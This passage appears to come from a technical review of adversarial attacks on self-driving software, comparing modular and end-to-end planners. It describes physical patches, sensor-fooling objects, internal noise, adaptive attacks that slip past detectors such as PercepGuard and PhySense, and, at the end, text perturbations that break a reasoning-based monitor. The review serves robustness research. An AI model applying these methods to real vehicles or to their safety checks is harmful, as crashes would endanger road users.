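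Following another car was harder to disrupt, requiring at least 63 missed detections. Small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so these failures are unlikely to happen by chance, and an attacker would need precise control over the detector's output. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't look for an image or object that would provide that control. Still, the results are a problem for the idea that explicit interfaces filter out small errors. The interfaces filter out small changes in confidence, but errors of a few centimetres get through and can cause a crash if they come at the right moment.

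### Two attacks that caused a crash in every simulated run

Many stacks combine cameras with lidar so that one sensor can correct the other. This works as long as the attacker can't fool both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, fooled both with a single object. They moved points on the surface of a computer model of a traffic cone by up to 2 centimetres in each direction, so that it looked slightly worn. Changing the cone's shape alters both the camera image and the pattern of lidar returns. In simulation, a car running Apollo 5.0 at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped for a normal cone every time.

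The camera and lidar detectors both missed the cone in every logged frame. Neither safeguard could help, because the fusion rules had no detections of the cone to combine and the tracker had no object to keep on record. Multiplying the sensors' miss rates can therefore understate how often both miss an object. If each missed it 10% of the time independently, both would miss it 1% of the time, but an object designed to fool both can make them fail together.

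Some of the processing steps had no usable gradient, so Cao and colleagues replaced them with smooth approximations while searching for the shape. Their search succeeded in all 100 recorded scenes, compared with 9% for a search without gradients and 8% for random dents of similar size. A tester using only the weaker methods would have concluded that Apollo's perception was fairly robust.

No real car has hit the altered cone. Cao and colleagues drove a lidar-equipped vehicle around a full-size altered cube, which the lidar detector found in only 1 of 108 frames. They tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where the altered cone escaped detection at 18 of 20 positions. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the detectors. Apollo 5.0 combines its sensor data with hand-written rules, and Cao and colleagues did not test neural networks that learn to combine it. A 2026 survey,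 *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, calls multi-sensor fusion an emerging threat.

The second attack targets steering, where the last safeguard is mechanical. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car centred in its lane while the driver watches the road. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify OpenPilot as end-to-end, but it counts as modular here because the version that Sato and colleagues tested used a neural network to detect the lane lines and a separate controller to steer between them.

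OpenPilot limits steering changes to 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if an attack on one camera frame caused the controller to command a 90-degree turn, the steering could move only 1.25 degrees before the next frame, and at 45 mph the car would drift by at most 0.3 millimetres. The car has to drift 73.5 centimetres to leave its lane on a highway, so an attack on a single frame can't push it out.

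The effects of a sustained attack can build up, because each frame starts from where the last one left the car. Sato and colleagues designed a pattern of dirt-like stains on a road patch that bends the detected lane lines to one side. While optimising the pattern, they calculated how the car would move in response to each frame and what its camera would then see. In tests on 80 recorded stretches of road, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and pushed the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds a driver typically takes to react. With a 12-metre patch, the attack worked in 66% of cases, while a version optimised one frame at a time, without accounting for the car's movement, never worked.

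In simulation, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions in each of two settings. The simulated patch was 70 metres long and more than 5 metres wide, which gives the attacker a very large area to work with. For a test with a real Toyota Camry, Sato and colleagues fed the false lane lines directly into the software instead of using a patch. The car hit cardboard obstacles in all ten trials, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. A separate safety module achieves little if it gets its input from the part under attack. The lane-departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering.

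For these two attacks and the redesigned stop-sign patches, the designers studied what the later parts of the stack would do and built the attack around it. The older stop-sign attacks, which aimed only at the detector, failed.

### Attacking one stack at different points

More recent work attacks complete driving programs more often, but these programs are not always modular. For example, at least two of the three agents that Wong and colleagues attacked are learned policies with rules attached. The newest test of a modular design is a master's thesis by Dinashi (2026), *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, which uses a simulated car with two neural networks. The first marks the lane in the camera image, and the second uses both the marked lane and the original image to output a steering angle.

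With full knowledge of the parameters, Dinashi attacked each network separately with small digital perturbations and measured how often and how quickly the car failed. Attacks on the steering network made the car fail rapidly. Attacks on the lane network needed a substantially larger budget for a comparable effect. Random noise of the same size as the successful steering attacks barely changed the steering output. Training the steering network on attacked images made it less sensitive to them, and the car drove better under attack.

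This seems to support the view that explicit interfaces protect a car, since damage to the marked lane was slow to affect the steering. But the weaker result may also come partly from a less direct attack. An attack on the lane network is designed to spoil the lane markings, which doesn't necessarily push the car in a harmful direction, whereas an attack on the steering network targets the steering itself. The first stop-sign patches had a similar limitation.

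The steering network is also unusual for a modular stack. Like a direct policy, it turns a camera image into a steering angle, but it also takes the marked lane as an input. An attacker who can alter the image it receives doesn't need to fool the lane detector. The weakest point the thesis found in this agent is therefore the part that most resembles end-to-end driving. The thesis has no single-network car for comparison, though, so its results don't show whether removing the lane detector would have made the agent easier to attack.

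## How an attack passes through a jointly trained planner

The earliest attacks on end-to-end driving had to pass through only one network. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) targeted policies that map a single camera image directly to a steering angle. It optimised one image for a roadside billboard to disturb the steering in every frame as the car drove past. In physical tests, the average steering error reached 26 degrees. The paper converts steering error into sideways drift as v · t · sin(error), where v is the car's speed and t is the time between steering decisions. At 40 mph, an error of about 16 degrees gives a drift of one metre in 0.2 seconds. This overstates the danger because the formula assumes that the car changes direction instantly. Under OpenPilot's steering limit, the steering would take about 0.65 seconds to turn by 16 degrees.

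In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator, let the model drive, and counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane or the road. Right turns were the easiest to attack and driving straight the hardest, though a longer search found lines that worked there too. The network apparently responded to the lines partly as it would to the kerb or barrier in a typical left turn, and steered sharply left. Some patterns made the car follow a route the attacker had chosen. The search ran each pattern in the simulator, which took 20 to 40 seconds, and used the results to choose the next one. It did not use the unbroken chain of derivatives from path to pixels, which is a main reason to expect end-to-end policies to be easy targets.

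*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) attacked steering and speed together. The method computes one faint noise pattern for each of 14 short driving videos, giving more weight to whichever error is lagging. The noise changed no colour value by more than 2 out of 255, yet it shifted the steering of CILRS, a direct policy trained in CARLA, by 29 degrees on average and its speed by 22 km/h. On real videos, the steering of another policy, MotionTransformer, was off by only 3.5 degrees, even with a limit of 5 out of 255. MotionTransformer also uses optical flow, a record of how the picture moves between frames, which the attack did not alter. The tests used recorded video, so they don't show where the cars would have gone.

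### Queries instead of boxes

A jointly trained planner gives an attacker more places to interfere. UniAD first merges its camera images into a top-down view of the scene. Its tracking module then produces a query, a learned vector, for each road user, and its mapping module produces queries for lanes, crossings and the drivable area. The motion module uses both sets to predict where each road user will go. It also outputs a query for the car itself, which represents what the car is about to do. The planning module turns this query into a path. A separate occupancy module predicts which areas other road users will occupy, and UniAD uses that prediction only in an optional final step that moves the finished path away from them.

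In the scene with the parked vans, noise in the camera image changes the pedestrian's query. The motion module uses the changed query, so the car's own query and path may change too, even if the box on the display still looks right.

VAD does the same job with a lighter design. Its designers call it vectorised because it represents lane boundaries and the movements of road users as lines and points rather than as a grid. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked both planners in 2024, report that VAD has no clear divisions between modules, but they could still add noise to its representations of detected objects, the map, predicted motion and the plan.

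### Adding noise at every interface

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, used UniAD's structure against it. Their Module-Wise Attack adds noise in five places: the images, the road-user queries, the map queries, the predicted-motion queries and the car's own query. It looks for the noise that makes this sum as large as possible:

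L = L(track) + L(map) + L(motion) + L(occupancy) + L(plan)

Each term is the loss that UniAD's developers used to train that module, so a high total means the modules are doing badly overall. Ten times, the attack runs the planner, computes how the total changes with every noise value, adjusts all five sets of noise at once to raise the total, and trims them to their limits. It also subtracts a small penalty for the size of the noise from the total.

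The comparison included two attacks that changed only the images, altering each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. One computed new noise for each image, and the other used the same noise for all of them. A tracking accuracy of 1 is perfect.

| Attack on UniAD | Tracking accuracy | Path error | Planned paths that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| Same noise for every image | 0.231 | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
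| New noise for each image | 0.008 | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Module-Wise Attack | 0.000 | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The last row has little to do with an attacker outside the car, though it is the one most likely to be quoted as proof that learned interfaces are dangerous. Someone who controls only a billboard, a road surface or another vehicle can change what the cameras record but can't add chosen numbers to a query inside the car's computer. An attacker who could do that could presumably overwrite the planned path directly. The first three rows are more relevant to an outside attacker, but even those assume that the attacker can edit the camera images.

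The size of the internal noise is also hard to interpret. Sadeghi and colleagues moved detected cars by an average of 6 centimetres, which is clearly a small error. But a change of 0.2 in one number of a learned vector could be trivial or enormous, depending on the values that the vector normally takes. *RobustE2E* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a set of robustness tests for end-to-end planners, applied the same limit to internal features as to images because there was no established guideline for features. The Module-Wise Attack therefore can't show that queries are more sensitive than boxes. It is more useful for finding which connections inside UniAD matter most to its plan.

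### Damage to a module and damage to the plan

*RobustE2E* tested UniAD against six kinds of attack and 17 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as fog and blur. On average, tracking accuracy fell from 0.576 to 0.148, while the lane-mapping score fell by only about 5%. Path error rose from 1.08 to 1.72 metres.

These averages probably make the attacks look milder than they were. Zhang and colleagues ran five of the same attacks on UniAD, with the same stated limit and number of steps, and the path errors ranged from 1.56 to 2.47 metres and averaged 2.05. If the 1.72 average also included the stronger Module-Wise Attack, it would be hard to explain unless it included the fog and blur too. The averages probably also make the mapping module look tougher than it was. In the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, new noise for each image cut UniAD's lane score from 31% to 17%. Even without an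 attack, the two papers report different tracking accuracies, 0.367 and 0.576, for the same planner and dataset.

A more informative experiment in *RobustE2E* added noise at one place at a time, optimised to increase the error of either a nearby module or the final plan. Noise aimed at the modules increased the error in predicted motion by 2.32 metres on average. Noise aimed at the plan increased it by only 0.19 metres but did more damage to the plan itself.

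This would be expected if most predictions don't matter to the car at a given moment. An attacker can raise the motion loss by ruining the forecasts for a dozen cars on the other side of the road without shifting the one forecast that the plan depends on. The old stop-sign patches had the same weakness, and Wang, Luo and colleagues had to redesign them around the car's braking distance. With UniAD, the attacker only has to replace the motion loss with a planning loss and use its derivatives to find input changes that alter the plan. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that joint training makes a planner easier to attack, though that doesn't necessarily lead to more crashes.

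It also means the Module-Wise Attack is weaker than it could be. Its sum of five losses rewards damage that never affects the path. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an attack that added noise in the same places but targeted only the plan, and that version did the most harm. Their figures imply a path error of roughly 6 metres for UniAD. A tester who wants to measure S(b) should therefore target the driving outcome, even when the other losses are available.

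The connection between tracking and motion appears to be the most sensitive. In *RobustE2E*, noise there disturbed the plan more than noise in the images or between mapping and motion. Noise in the input to the occupancy module hardly changed the path error, which makes sense because UniAD uses occupancy only for the final adjustment. The attacks mostly leave out that adjustment because it has no usable derivatives. A more careful attacker would include it, since Li and colleagues found that the adjustment can push a path into the kerb even without an attack.

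Two of the failures on recorded drives look much like failures of a modular stack. In one, an attack made UniAD predict that parked cars were about to move. The planner steered to avoid the predicted movement, which never happened, and its path ran into a stationary vehicle on the left. This resembles the attack in which ordinary objects beside the road made a modular stack predict that a parked car would pull out, though in that case the self-driving car braked. In the other failure, UniAD wrongly mapped an area ahead on the left as not drivable and planned a sharp turn onto a lawn. UniAD passes on learned vectors instead of boxes, but both mistakes still reached the plan.

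### When the planner drives

Path error can't show whether the car recovers, so *RobustE2E* also put ST-P3, an older and simpler jointly trained planner, in control of a simulated car. The attackers computed a fixed noise pattern for each camera from real street images in nuScenes and added it to the camera images in CARLA. Over six experiments in different weather in one simulated town, the average driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5. In one run the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on. In another it crossed to the far side of the road and got stuck.

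That is a large loss, and the attacker didn't need to compute new noise as the car moved. *RobustE2E* gives the noise limit as 0.2 without a pixel scale, so it isn't clear how strong the noise was or which budget b the score of 29.5 belongs to. If colour values run from 0 to 1, each could change by up to 51 of 255 levels, which anyone would notice. If they run from 0 to 255, the change is at most a fifth of one level, too small for an ordinary image file to store.

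The same paper reports an attack on JetBot, a small robot car that ran a direct policy on a test track of about 6 square metres. Faint noise also made it veer off course. The paper concludes from these two cases that complete driving systems amplify the weaknesses of the models inside them. That could be true, but ST-P3 and JetBot's policy are different models from UniAD, and the attacks were different. Showing amplification would require measuring the same planner under the same noise, both on recordings and while driving.

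Zhang and colleagues come closer to this, because they tested UniAD and VAD both on recordings and in CARLA. On the recordings they used AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks with full access to the planner. In CARLA they used fixed noise, computed in advance from CARLA images.

| | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, no attack | 1.08 m | 0.73 m |
| Path error, AutoAttack | 2.55 m | 1.35 m |
| Driving score, no attack | 39.4 | 37.7 |
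| Driving score, fixed noise | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| Emergency-braking tests passed, no attack | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Emergency-braking tests passed, fixed noise | 7.3% | 0% |

On recordings, VAD looks less fragile than UniAD. Its path error rose by 0.62 metres, against 1.47 for UniAD, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its vectorised design may make it more resilient. The ranking reversed in simulation, where the planners had to drive. VAD lost 12 points and UniAD lost 1.5, which is less than the 5 points or so by which one model's score can vary between runs. The attacks also differed, so the reversal can't be attributed to driving alone, but it is a good reason not to rank architectures by path error. UniAD's small loss is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the attack halved the number of emergency-braking tests it passed, and it had failed most of them even without the attack.

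Some of the VAD results suggest that the attacks on recordings were too weak. An attack that took one step along the gradient raised VAD's path error to 0.96 metres, but one that took five smaller steps under the same limit raised it only to 0.93. More steps should do at least as much damage unless the search is going badly or is maximising something other than the path error. The second explanation fits here, because the attacks maximised the total loss of all the modules. VAD's 1.35 metres is therefore better read as a lower bound on the largest path error an attacker could cause at this budget.

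Zhang and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate a defence. They trained both planners further on attacked examples, with noise at every interface, so that the modules would learn to cope with disturbed inputs. UniAD's path error under AutoAttack fell from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, while its error without an attack rose from 1.08 to 1.28. That seems a reasonable trade. VAD's was much worse, since its error under attack fell by 11 centimetres and its error without an attack rose by 35. VAD's absolute fragility still fell a great deal, mostly because of that rise in its error without an attack.

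The retrained VAD also had a lower path error under the five-step attack (0.89 metres) than with no attack (1.08 metres), which would not happen if the attack had maximised path error. Its CARLA results are uncertain too, because the paper gives its score under attack as 35.4 in a table and 26.9 in the text. Lu Wang and Tianyuan Zhang also co-wrote all three papers on attacks against UniAD discussed here, so replication by an outside group would be valuable.

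### Planners that choose from a list

Many newer planners start with a fixed list of candidate paths, score each one against the camera images and drive the highest-scoring one. *Off the Rails* attacks this choice in four planners. DiffusionDrive adjusts and scores 20 candidates, while the three versions of GTRS choose from lists of 4,096 to 16,384. None of the four checks the chosen path afterwards with a separate rule.

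Suppose the path that brakes for the pedestrian scores 0.61 and the path that continues scores 0.58. An attack that lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 makes the planner choose the path that continues, and the car follows that path instead of just braking a little less. Choosing the top-scoring path makes these end-to-end policies as abrupt at that step as a modular stack is at its detector's cut-off, although end-to-end policies are sometimes described as smooth from pixels to path.

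Picking the winning path also stops derivatives, so the attacker uses a smooth approximation, much as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. The planner still picks a single path, but the attacker computes an average of all the candidates, weighted by their scores, and works out which pixel changes would make that average more dangerous.

Small margins alone don't show that these planners are easy to attack, so the case for fragility has to rest on the experiments. Let m be the gap between the two scores, d the size of the change in the image features, and K the most that a score can move per unit of change. The choice can't flip as long as 2Kd is smaller than m. *Off the Rails* presents the converse as a theorem, claiming that any larger change is enough to flip the choice. That doesn't follow, because K only limits how far a score can move, and the score may move less.

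Those experiments are fairly convincing evidence about attackers who can edit the images. The attack changed only the front camera's image, by at most 8 out of 255 per pixel value, and pushed the planned path towards driving on regardless of traffic, drifting sideways or braking suddenly. The patch attack covered half the height and width of a nearby vehicle in the image with a fixed pattern, instead of using new noise for each scene. The table gives the share of NAVSIM scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision.

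| Planner | No attack | Pixel noise | No attack, patch scenes | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

How much an attack harms GTRS-Dense depends on the attacker's goal. A standard attack that raised the planner's training loss left its collision rate practically unchanged at 8.0%, and one that scrambled its image features lowered the rate to 5.7%. An attack with the same pixel limit but a goal based on dangerous driving more than tripled the rate. GTRS-Dense combines several scores for each path, including predictions of whether it will hit something or leave the road, which seems to help against noise without a clear purpose. But the planner computes all of those scores from the same image features, so an attacker can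 mislead them together, as the altered traffic cone misled camera and lidar. The dangerous-driving attack also wasn't the strongest possible. In a smaller test, dropping its sudden-braking goal raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 49% to 57%.

The patch added about 2 percentage points to GTRS-Dense's collision rate, compared with 18 for pixel noise, though this quadrupled the low starting rate. The two increases aren't directly comparable because the patch was tested on different scenes, which needed a suitable vehicle close ahead. On a single driving log, the patch raised GTRS-Dense's rate from 8.33% to 33.33%. This is consistent with an increase from one to four collisions in twelve scenes, which is too few to support a general claim. On the same log, a patch of random colours raised DiffusionDrive's rate from 16.67% to 25%, which is probably one extra collision.

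A real attacker would face further obstacles. The experimenters inserted the patches into recorded images and didn't print them. Noise computed for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa. Even between GTRS planners, the noise lost most of its strength, so an attacker would need to compute it on the target planner or a very similar one. This doesn't protect every design reliably. Noise that Zhang and colleagues computed on VAD raised UniAD's path error from 1.08 to 2.12 metres, although noise computed on UniAD raised VAD's error by only 3 centimetres.

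### The missing modular stack

Noise too faint for most people to notice can make a jointly trained planner choose a much worse path, but it's much less clear that joint training is the cause. When noise generated separately for each image cut UniAD's tracking accuracy to almost nothing, its path error rose by 1.8 metres. A separately built detector would probably also miss most objects under noise designed for it, and would then pass a nearly empty road to its planner. None of the studies in this section tested such a stack under the same attack, so we don't know whether its path error would rise by more or less than 1.8 metres.

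Both papers draw conclusions about how coupling affects robustness, although neither tested a system without it. Zhang and colleagues say that tight coupling makes end-to-end planners particularly susceptible to attack, but both of the planners they tested are tightly coupled. *RobustE2E* reaches the opposite conclusion, crediting closer integration with making UniAD more robust than ST-P3, but ST-P3 is also jointly trained.

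## Whether checks on intermediate outputs stop attacks

In a modular stack, separate software can check the bounding boxes, tracks and lane lines before the planner acts on them. None of those experiments measured this possible advantage. It is probably the strongest argument for modularity, but it only holds if the checks still work against an attacker who knows about them.

### A person who moves like a car

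Suppose an attacker mounts a screen on the back of a truck and displays a pattern that makes the detector in the car behind label the truck "person". The car might then brake hard on a highway. PercepGuard, a check from *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), flags objects whose label doesn't fit their movement. A small recurrent network predicts each tracked object's type from the centre, height and width of its successive boxes, without using the image. If the network predicts "truck" where the detector reported "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

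The network needs about five frames. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their test videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, the boxes would move much less over five frames, and the network might need more frames.

The attacks in the main tests tried to make the detector classify a car as a person. Every row of the table except the first shows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew PercepGuard's parameters and optimised the pattern to fool both the detector and the check. The images were 416 by 416 pixels.

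| Data | What the attacker controlled | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings, check ignored | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 100% |
| Real recordings | Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | 99% |
| Real recordings | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 86% |
| Real recordings | Most of the image | 42% |
| Simulation, with speed data | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 99% |
| Simulation, with speed data | Most of the image | 97% |
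| Simulation, with speed data | Patch and the car's speed sensor | 85% |
| Simulation, with speed data | Patch, speed sensor and lidar | 73% |

The speed data are the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to it. They help because an object's box can be tall and thin like a person's, but a person can't stay 10 metres ahead of a car doing 40 mph. Man and colleagues say that speed data raised detection from 86% to 99%. But the 86% comes from real recordings with five types of object, and the 99% comes from a simulator with three. They also don't report results for the same adaptive attack in the simulator without speed data, so some of the improvement may come from the change of dataset.

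False alarms are a bigger practical problem than the 5% rate on real recordings suggests, because that rate applies to each object. If a street has 20 tracked objects and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning instead of telling it to ignore the object, but if the planner brakes in response, the car will often stop for no reason, and an attacker could make it stop by setting off the alarm.

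PercepGuard also caught 43 of 45 attacks staged with a real screen and a projector. In both misses the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The optimised patches in these trials were the small 20 × 20 size, which PercepGuard had caught almost every time on recordings. People drove both vehicles, so the trials didn't test how a self-driving car would respond to an alarm.

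### Errors that leave the label alone

Man and colleagues acknowledge that PercepGuard can't help if the attacker makes the pedestrian disappear, because there are no boxes to check. It therefore can't detect many of the attacks on modular stacks described earlier, including the stop-sign patches and the traffic cone that fooled both camera and lidar. The dirt-like road patch bent the detected lane lines, which PercepGuard doesn't check either.

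PercepGuard also does badly when the label is right and the box is slightly out of place. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, whose attack makes a parked car appear to pull out, reports that PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%). Against *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on camera systems that follow a chosen target, PercepGuard's average detection rate was 2.8%. Both rates are below the 5% at which it raises false alarms on ordinary driving, so an alarm would give the planner almost no information about whether one of these attacks was under way.

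*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks the detector's labels against more kinds of evidence. It estimates each object's size and motion in three dimensions, samples its surface texture in eight places, and classifies its behaviour and its interactions with other road users, such as following the car in front. A statistical model then chooses the label that best fits this evidence, taking account of nearby objects and earlier frames. If that label differs from the detector's, PhySense reports an attack and suggests its own label as a correction.

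On two real datasets and one simulated dataset, PhySense detected over 99% of the wrong labels and found the right one at least about 98% of the time. Its false alarm rate was zero on one real dataset and about 5% on each of the others, and it took 0.037 seconds on average. Removing size from the four kinds of evidence it uses cut the share of labels it corrected from 98% to 70%, and removing any one of the other three cut it to between 83% and 89%.

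Yu and colleagues also ran PercepGuard on their attacks. It detected 96% of them, but its false-alarm rate was 23%, compared with the 5% its developers had measured. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, partly because the attacks didn't work in every frame. This left gaps in an object's boxes, so the object seemed to jump forward at the speed of a car. A rival's test may not show PercepGuard at its best, but the difference between the two rates suggests that a false-alarm rate measured on one dataset is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

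PhySense did well against adaptive attacks too, though these were weaker than the ones against PercepGuard. Yu and colleagues tried three strategies:

- Disrupting the texture and behaviour evidence produced patterns of which 12% got past PhySense at least once.
- Using the combined output of the detector and PhySense to guide the search brought that share to 7%.
- Exploiting a shortcut, by which PhySense reuses a label that it and the detector agreed on in earlier frames, never worked.

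Parts of PhySense have no usable derivatives, so the attackers used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate patterns and keeps the best. Yu and colleagues write that the third search often got stuck and that the second might have done better with unlimited time. In such a case, Athalye and colleagues would suspect that the search had failed rather than that the defence had worked. In the traffic-cone study, a search without gradients also did far worse than one that used smooth approximations. PhySense might resist a better attack, but the 12% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

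Yu and colleagues used a Tesla Model 3 in the road tests only to record video, which they analysed with their own detector, so they did not test Tesla's driving software. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) presents another check on tracked objects, which reportedly forces an adaptive attacker to use perturbations 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on trackers needed.

### Driving more cautiously when unsure

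A planner can also respond to uncertainty without deciding whether there is an attack. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, tried this on OpenPilot against the dirty-road attack. "End-to-end" in their title means the defence covers perception, planning and control, which are separate modules in OpenPilot.

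The original OpenPilot already used the network's confidence in the lane lines to decide where to steer. It followed a weighted average of the left line, the right line and a path that the network predicted directly, and the weights depended on that confidence. As the car approached the patch, confidence in the lines dropped, so OpenPilot relied more on the predicted path. The attack had bent that path too, because the same network produced both the path and the lane lines.

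Jiao and colleagues estimated two kinds of uncertainty for each point on a lane line. They trained the network to output a variance for noise in the data, σ²(data). For the model's own uncertainty, σ²(model), they ran the network 20 times with a random fifth of its units switched off and measured how much the answers varied. The total is

σ²(total) = σ²(data) + σ²(model)

When overall confidence falls below a threshold, the system shifts each lane line by σ(total) to get a more cautious boundary, and gives less weight to the more uncertain side. It can also reuse the most confident output from the last seven frames (0.35 seconds). The controller then steers within the cautious boundaries and brakes.

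In closed-loop simulation at 20 metres per second, the patch pushed the car running the original OpenPilot off course by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to leave the lane. With the new planner and controller, the car deviated by 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane. Deviation is more informative than a detection rate because it measures how the car moved.

But the attacker wasn't trying to keep the network's confidence high. An adaptive attacker would look for a patch that bends the lines while keeping confidence above the threshold, so that the defence never switches on. Jiao and colleagues didn't test this or report a false-alarm rate. An attacker could also exploit the braking, since a patch that only lowers confidence would slow the car on an open highway. Under S(b), a wrongful stop is a failure, so a fair test of the defence must include that attack.

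### A correct box and a bad plan

Software like PercepGuard could also check the boxes that UniAD displays, but UniAD's planner uses learned vectors instead of those boxes. In a modular stack, the planner computes the plan f₃(y) from the same list of boxes y that the check examined. A jointly trained planner computes f₃(z) from the learned vectors z, and a separate decoder d produces the displayed boxes, y = d(z).

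Because z contains far more numbers than y, many changes to z do not change the boxes. If the planner responds to some of those changes, an attacker can look for an image that alters the plan without moving a box, which PercepGuard would not flag.

*RobustE2E* provides some evidence that this can happen. Noise aimed at UniAD's plan damaged the plan more than noise aimed at its modules did, and it disturbed the predicted motion much less, even though it wasn't designed to keep the predictions accurate. None of the attacks on UniAD described so far had to keep the readable outputs clean, so it isn't known how much damage an attack with that constraint could do. The attacker may have less freedom than the vectors' number of dimensions suggests, because the attacker can change only the image and training keeps the vectors closely related to the boxes.

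Correct-looking boxes don't guarantee a good plan in a modular stack either. Sadeghi and colleagues caused a crash with tiny perception errors that would probably have passed any plausibility check. The modular stack has the limited advantage that all the planner's information about other road users passes through an interface that software can check, though the check may still miss an error that leads to a bad plan.

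Every design produces a path or a command, however, and software can check that too. It can also check the raw input, as the detector in *AD²* does by comparing camera images with one another. Neither check requires the driving policy to output boxes.

### Navigation rules on end-to-end agents

Wong and colleagues tested checks on the final output in their CARLA experiments. All three agents are end-to-end policies that drive from camera images without lidar. Rails outputs driving commands, NEAT outputs waypoints (points along the path the car should take), and TCP outputs both. A controller turns waypoints into steering and throttle. NEAT and TCP have the satellite-navigation rule described earlier, which overrides waypoints that point too far off the route.

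The attacker had the network's weights but no access to the controller, the rules or the satellite positioning. Wong and colleagues drove each agent through the chosen spot several times, recorded its camera images, and optimised a patch on the road to work across all the images. To stop an agent that outputs waypoints, they minimised the waypoints' distance from the car. To steer an agent, they pushed its predicted speed and direction towards chosen values.

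Wong and colleagues placed the stopping patches on a straight road. Against TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting stopped the car. A patch corrected for lighting stopped it in all three trials, though the researchers had helped somewhat by switching off lighting effects on the patch's surface.

The steering patches were meant to send the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road, or to make it miss a right turn. Wong and colleagues also ran tests in which they replaced the predicted direction with a constant turn instead of using a patch, to separate the effects of the network from those of the software after it.

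| | TCP | NEAT | Rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping patch | Car stopped | Car stopped | Car stopped |
| Steering patch, rules on | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | Not reported |
| Steering patch, rules off | Left lane | Stayed in lane | Not reported |
| Forced direction, rules on | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | Not reported |
| Forced direction, rules off | Left lane | Left lane | Not reported |

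The rules clearly protected TCP from the patch, but the result for NEAT is harder to interpret. The patch failed even with NEAT's rules turned off, and Wong and colleagues suggest that NEAT's controller smoothed out the error. But the same controller did not smooth out a constant forced turn, so a patch with a stronger or longer-lasting effect on the network might have worked.

The rules only compare directions, so they didn't prevent the stopping attacks. A navigation target gives no reason to override a stationary car, because the car isn't heading the wrong way. To catch a wrongful stop, a check would need independent evidence that the road was clear.

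The steering result is also weaker evidence of security than it may seem, because the attacker optimised the patches against the networks alone. Someone who knew the rule could try to keep the waypoints just inside its limit and push the car slightly to one side in every frame, much as the dirty-road attack built up its drift on OpenPilot. Wong and colleagues calculate that the rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but the rest are still open to attack. Someone who could falsify the satellite position might even use the rule itself to attack the car. According to earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite, such rules can also cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

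Still, these policies are end-to-end, and a few lines of ordinary code kept them in their lanes when their networks got the direction wrong. The protection came from comparing the network's output with readings from a sensor that the patch couldn't affect, and didn't depend on splitting perception from planning.

### Written reasoning as a check

Some newer end-to-end policies, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, output a short written explanation along with their planned path, such as "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle". If the explanation reliably matched the path, a monitor could stop the car whenever the two disagreed or the explanation made no sense.

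*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked Alpamayo-1 and Alpamayo-1.5 through their text input and left the camera images unchanged. The attacker could change capitalization, scramble words and add character errors, as a speech-to-text system might, but had to keep the meaning. In open-loop tests on 195 recorded scenes, the attacker had up to 100 tries per scene.

| | Alpamayo-1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
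|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which some attempt changed the meaning of the reasoning | 76–89% | 42–63% |
| Scenes in which some attempt added over 1 metre of path error | 34% | 12% |

The ranges cover different parts of the reasoning, such as the object it mentions or the action it proposes. The reasoning was much easier to change than the path, and the two changes were only weakly correlated. Alpamayo-1's collision rate fell by 0.9 percentage points when attacks changed its overall reasoning, but rose by 5.8 points when they changed its path. A monitor that checked the reasoning would therefore flag many harmless paths and miss some dangerous ones.

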